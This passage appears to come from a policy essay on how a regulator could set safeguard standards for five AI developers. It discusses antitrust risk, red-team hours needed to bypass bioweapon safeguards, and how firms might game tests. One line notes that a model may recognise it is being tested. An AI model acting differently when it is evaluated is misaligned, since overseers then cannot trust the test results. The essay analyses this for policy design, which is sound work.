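| 1 | Public pressure | No |
| 2 | A collective agreement | Yes |
| 3 | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | Yes |
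| 4 | The law | No |

The second and third versions carry the most risk under competition law. The first gives a developer little protection against rivals that ignore the pressure, so the fourth is the most reliable.

This concern became more than theoretical in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within hours (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

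American courts do not infer an agreement merely because competitors say or do similar things, so the subscribers will need more evidence than the timing. A conditional offer is harder to defend than a general call for caution. Lawfare, a website on law and security, quotes an earlier Anthropic essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's six-week delay carries less legal risk because the company did not make it conditional on what anyone else did.

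Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said safety work need not wait for one. Felstead suggests other remedies. Congress could extend a law that limits damages for joint research but excludes agreements to restrict output, or copy its 2015 exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The competition authorities could replace the guidelines they withdrew in December 2024, or review particular proposals in advance.

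In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Their view seems right for sharing test methods and incident reports, where the main obstacle is legal uncertainty. A broad exemption would also protect developers that met to keep safety standards low, and students in the collusion experiments were able to keep their costs high with little more than a chat window.

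A government that sets the standard itself avoids much of the problem, because each developer then obeys the regulator instead of making a deal with its rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours combining collective action among developers with government intervention.

### A scheme for five developers

Suppose a regulator oversees five developers, A to E, and wants to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons. It hires an outside body to measure how many hours skilled testers need to find a reusable way past each developer's safeguards. The averages are 40 hours for A, 30 for B, 20 each for C and D, and 10 for E.

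The regulator first sets an absolute floor of eight hours, based on what attackers could plausibly manage and how much damage the models could help them do. It does this without looking at the five results. A developer below the floor may not offer its model, and the regulator raises the floor as models become more dangerous. Eventually it could ask for a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as an aspiration for AI, so the regulator needs a simpler test for now.

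The regulator then sets a target above the floor, based on the best practice any developer has demonstrated at a known cost. A achieves its 40 hours with a filter that adds 3% to the computing needed to run its model. The regulator has announced that it will base targets on any proven safeguard that adds no more than 5%, so A's filter qualifies. Three teams of testers needed 48, 40 and 32 hours to get past it. The regulator uses the lowest figure, 32, because a single very good result may be luck. The other developers have six months to reach 32 hours by any method.

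The 5% limit would exclude some real safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin, so the regulator would need direct evidence that its benefits justified the cost before basing a target on it. Anthropic's newer filters add about 1% and would easily qualify. No cost limit applies to the floor, and if a developer cannot afford to meet the floor, its model is too expensive to offer safely.

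The regulator never lowers the target because a rival has weakened its protections. It may lower the target only on evidence about the safeguard itself, for instance if testers find that they can bypass the filter in an afternoon or that it blocks legitimate medical research.

Developers can ask for exceptions, but none can lower the standard below the floor. E runs a small, cheap model, and A's filter would increase its computing by 12%. The regulator could give E a year instead of six months to find a cheaper method. D releases its weights, so users can delete a filter. Because this makes D's model more dangerous, it does not justify leniency. D would have to find protections that still work after users download the model, or keep its most dangerous models closed.

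The regulator should publish each exception along with its end date. It should also look for advantages that developers do not mention, since the water companies' claims show what happens when only firms with a disadvantage make claims.

This scheme can work with five developers because it needs only one working example, reliable tests and a cost figure. The regulator does not have to estimate what a normal developer would achieve, or how size and business model affect the result. Anthropic's third promise already follows similar logic, though Anthropic decides for itself whether a rival's protection is better and affordable.

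### Developer A drops its filter

Now suppose A removes its filter before the others have copied it, to save computing power and attract customers annoyed by refusals. Its safeguards then last only four hours. The table compares the standards under a marginal-risk clause, a rule that each developer must match the average of the other four, and the regulator's scheme.

| Developer | Result before A's change | Marginal-risk clause | Average of rivals | Regulator's scheme |
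|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 hours | No set minimum | 20 hours | 32 hours |
| B | 30 hours | Just over 4 hours | 13.5 hours | 32 hours |
| C | 20 hours | Just over 4 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| D | 20 hours | Just over 4 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| E | 10 hours | Just over 4 hours | 18.5 hours | 32 hours |

The figures for the marginal-risk clause show how far the other developers could relax their safeguards if they had to stay more protective than A and judged that the overall risk would barely change. A developer that took OpenAI's other conditions seriously might not relax its safeguards at all.

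Under the average rule, A's decision lowers every rival's target by nine hours. B could cut its protections by more than half and still comply. A would have to get back to 20 hours, but its lapse would continue to affect everyone. If each developer exactly meets its target and the regulator keeps recalculating, the five results move closer together while their total stays at 84 hours, so all five settle at 16.8. If A had kept its filter, the total would have been 120 hours and they would have settled at 24.

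The average rule is still much better than the marginal-risk clause. It raises the weakest result from E's original 10 hours to 16.8, which helps if attackers look for the easiest model. The regulator's scheme does better because A's lapse doesn't change the others' target. A is also below the scheme's eight-hour floor, so it must immediately restore its protections or withdraw the model, whereas the average rule has no floor.

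If B, C, D and E each spend $1 billion a year on running their models and A's filter adds 3%, copying it costs them $120 million a year in total. The regulator has to believe that the reduction in risk is worth at least that much, and comparing the developers cannot show whether it is.

### What could go wrong

Developers will look for cheaper ways to pass the tests than becoming safer. A developer that knows the testers' usual techniques can block those and leave its model vulnerable to others, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The outside body can change its testers and compare its results with records of ordinary use, but it will always be somewhat behind. Developers can also game the cost limit. If A does not want its rivals to have its filter, or does not want to be bound to its own best result, it can attribute a few other expenses to the filter and report a cost of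 5.1%. The regulator therefore has to measure the computing itself.

Leakage to foreign models is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 people try to misuse the five developers' models and 10 succeed. The scheme reduces the success rate from 10% to 2% for those who stay with these models, but some switch to a foreign model on which 40% succeed. If more than 21 of the 100 switch, the scheme increases the number of successes.

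A country can apply the floor to any company that sells to its residents, wherever the company is based, but it cannot easily stop people from downloading model weights. This is the most persuasive reason to let developers take account of rivals, but it justifies relaxing only protections that attackers can avoid by switching models, not protections against bad medical advice or loss of control.

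All five developers might also copy a safeguard with a hidden flaw. If five different safeguards each have an independent 10% chance of such a flaw, the chance that all five have one is one in 100,000, compared with 10% if everyone uses the same safeguard. But an attacker needs only one weak model, and the chance that at least one safeguard is flawed is 41% with five different safeguards and 10% with a shared one. Diversity helps when society needs at least one developer's system to keep working, but hurts when a single failure is enough to cause harm. The scheme sets a target for results, so developers can use different methods, but copying A will often be the cheapest way to comply.

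Leading developers could use the target against smaller rivals. Trent argues that "pacing the frontier" protects the companies already ahead. A safeguard with high fixed costs could also protect them. The regulator can reduce this danger by including fixed costs in its limit and by paying for the tests itself.

The scheme could also discourage the improvements it relies on. Suppose customers who value safety bring A $15 million a year in profit because its filter is the best available. Once its rivals have to match the filter, A loses that advantage and may regret deploying it. The regulator could charge each of A's four rivals $4 million a year for a fixed period and pay the $16 million to A in return for a full description of how the filter works.

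Amodei thinks developers already have good reasons to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, and Mowshowitz objects that the leading developers' practices are still woefully inadequate. Still, the account suggests that a developer can gain something from a safety improvement before its rivals copy it. If a regulator required rivals to copy it within weeks, the developer would lose most of that gain, so the six-month delay may be as important as the fee.
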